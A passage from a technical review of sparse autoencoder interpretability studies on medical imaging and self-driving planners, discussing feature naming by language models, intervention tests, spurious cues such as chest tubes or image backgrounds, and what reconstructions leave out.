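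Feature 15699 responded to the image background. Nakka sees this as evidence that the network partly relies on a wrong cue. However, the feature was active in images with and without calcifications, and a feature that raises every patient's score equally doesn't change the AUC. Switching off the feature would have shown whether it affects the prediction.

| Study | Who checked the names | Did an intervention test the feature's effect? | Did it expose a wrong cue? |
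|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | The language model that wrote them | No | No |
| Renzulli and colleagues | The language model that wrote them | No | No, but some names include tubes or devices |
| Abdulaal and colleagues | No systematic check | Yes, for two features, on generated images | No |
| Nakka | No names; comparison with marked regions | Yes, for groups of features, on the prediction | Possibly, a background feature |

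The second column lists no clinicians. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step, and Renzulli and colleagues write that medical experts still need to validate the names. No published reader study appears to have had clinicians use SAE features to make a diagnosis, though dermatologists have taken part in such studies of concept-based explanations.

In a small test of SAE-Rad's finished reports, one radiologist corrected 30 reports on ten X-rays without knowing which system had written each one. The radiologist changed or deleted 45 of SAE-Rad's 59 sentences and 52 of CheXagent's 62. Three of SAE-Rad's errors were clinically significant, compared with eight of CheXagent's. With ten X-rays and one reader, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the radiologist did not judge the autoencoder's features.

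### Driving, aviation and rail

Two studies of self-driving models did more to test what features do. Both concern planners, networks that turn camera images and other data directly into a path for the car.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained SAEs on a planner that takes the front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. They used an image editor to turn green traffic lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, leaving the other inputs unchanged. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping.

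They then raised the features that had responded most to the edits, one at a time, and measured the effect on braking. A feature that goes up when the light turns red should cause more braking when raised by hand. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explains only about 3% of the variation in the effect. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment consistently positive but moderate, though it is a weak basis for predicting a feature's effect from what it responds to.

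Many of the features also depended on inputs other than the image. In a test that combined 9,000 images with different instructions and motion histories, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interaction with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds did not depend on the image. A feature whose most strongly activating images all show red lights might therefore respond to the car already slowing down.

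*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies two driving planners, GTRS and iPAD. The researchers named the SAE features themselves, using heatmaps and the images that activated each feature most strongly. GTRS gives each possible path separate scores for criteria such as collisions, lane keeping and obeying traffic lights. To measure a feature's influence, the researchers replaced its activation with its average value and recorded how each score changed.

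Features for a car directly ahead influenced the collision scores, as they should, but also the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, in which a close car ahead often coincides with a junction or a red light. This is stronger evidence that a model uses a wrong cue than the background feature in mammograms, because they measured the feature's effect on a specific output. They also found that removing iPAD's rear camera changed none of its feature activations, so that planner apparently ignores what is behind the car.

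Both planners were tested on recorded data rather than on the road, which is an important limit. Gagvani and colleagues compared planned paths with recorded drives, so they didn't measure what would happen if a car acted on an edited feature. Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features linked to errors improved driving scores on recorded scenes.

In aviation, the closest work is *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a network that classifies pictures of aircraft. That is a different task from detecting a runway or another plane during flight. There appears to be no comparable study of a rail perception system.

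### A plausible name for the wrong thing

Four of the 21 feature names in MedSAE combine a disease with lines, tubes or a device. Such combinations are common in hospital images because doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a tube in the chest. A feature that detects only the tube could easily get the name "pneumothorax".

The detection test might not catch this mistake. Suppose 24 of the 30 films that activate the tube feature show a collapsed lung, but only 3 of the 30 other films do. The name "pneumothorax" would then be right for 24 + 27 = 51 of the 60 films, an accuracy of 85%, which is higher than for any name in MedSAE. Yet the feature would stay inactive on a film of an untreated collapsed lung.

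The instructions to the language model can make wrong names more likely. Renzulli and colleagues asked MedGemma for a precise and creative description and told it to ignore images that didn't fit. Abdulaal and colleagues asked Claude for a single, specific explanation and did not give it the option of saying there was no common theme. In their worked example, Claude's name for a feature combined "enlarged cardiac silhouette" with abnormalities of the aorta. According to Claude's notes, only five of the ten reports mentioned both, and two mentioned neither. Both signs are common in older people, so the feature might partly track age.

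Naming features from reports also risks mistaking an image artifact for a disease. If the pneumonia network had a feature for one clinic's lettering, the radiologists' reports would almost certainly not mention the lettering, but they would mention the diseases common at that clinic. Claude could then name the feature "severe pneumonia", and reading the reports more carefully would not reveal the error, because the evidence is only in the images.

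*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations to be testable by controlled experiments as well as understandable to people. To test the tube feature, researchers could collect films with a tube but no collapsed lung, and films with a collapsed lung but no tube, and see which activate the feature. Radiologists who don't know the feature's proposed name could also describe the images that activate it. Both checks take expert time, so a hospital might reserve them for features that strongly affect the diagnosis.

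### The part the features leave out

SAE-Rad's features leave out 15.7% of the variation in the activations and MedSAE's about 2%. Motzkus and Bernhard tested how much such gaps matter in GTRS. They put each SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations and measured a combined driving score:

| SAE | Variation reproduced | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 64 features | 96.5% | 0.485 |
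| TopK, 128 features | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| TopK, 256 features | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| TopK, 1,024 features, 128 active | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Archetypal, 1,024 features | 87.3% | 0.151 |

The SAE with 128 features reproduced more of the variation than the one with 64, but the car would have driven worse with it. So the small part an SAE omits can matter more than its size suggests. The Archetypal SAE, which did well in Fel and colleagues' tests on photographs, did very badly here. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that it memorised particular drives, because the data contain many similar frames from the same scene.

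Nakka reports that putting the SAE into Mammo-CLIP lowered the AUC by less than 2%, though an average can hide larger changes for individual patients. When Abdulaal and colleagues generated their edited X-rays, they added back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of one feature, but the edited X-rays then contain information that the features don't explain.

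The training data affect which concepts an SAE's features leave out. An SAE trained only on normal anatomy, like the one for CT and MRI slices, had no examples from which to learn a feature for tumours. If a scan shows a liver tumour, the SAE might not reconstruct the tumour's effect on the activations, or the tumour might raise the activation of features with names such as "liver". Either way, a doctor could not identify the tumour from the list of active features.

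The reviewer of the pneumonia network could look for such gaps in two ways. She could run every test film twice, once with the original activations and once with the SAE's reconstruction, and examine the patients whose diagnosis changes. She could also subtract the reconstruction from the original activations and train a simple classifier to detect pneumonia from the remainder. If the classifier works on new films, the SAE has left out information about the disease, and its features don't cover everything the network could be using.
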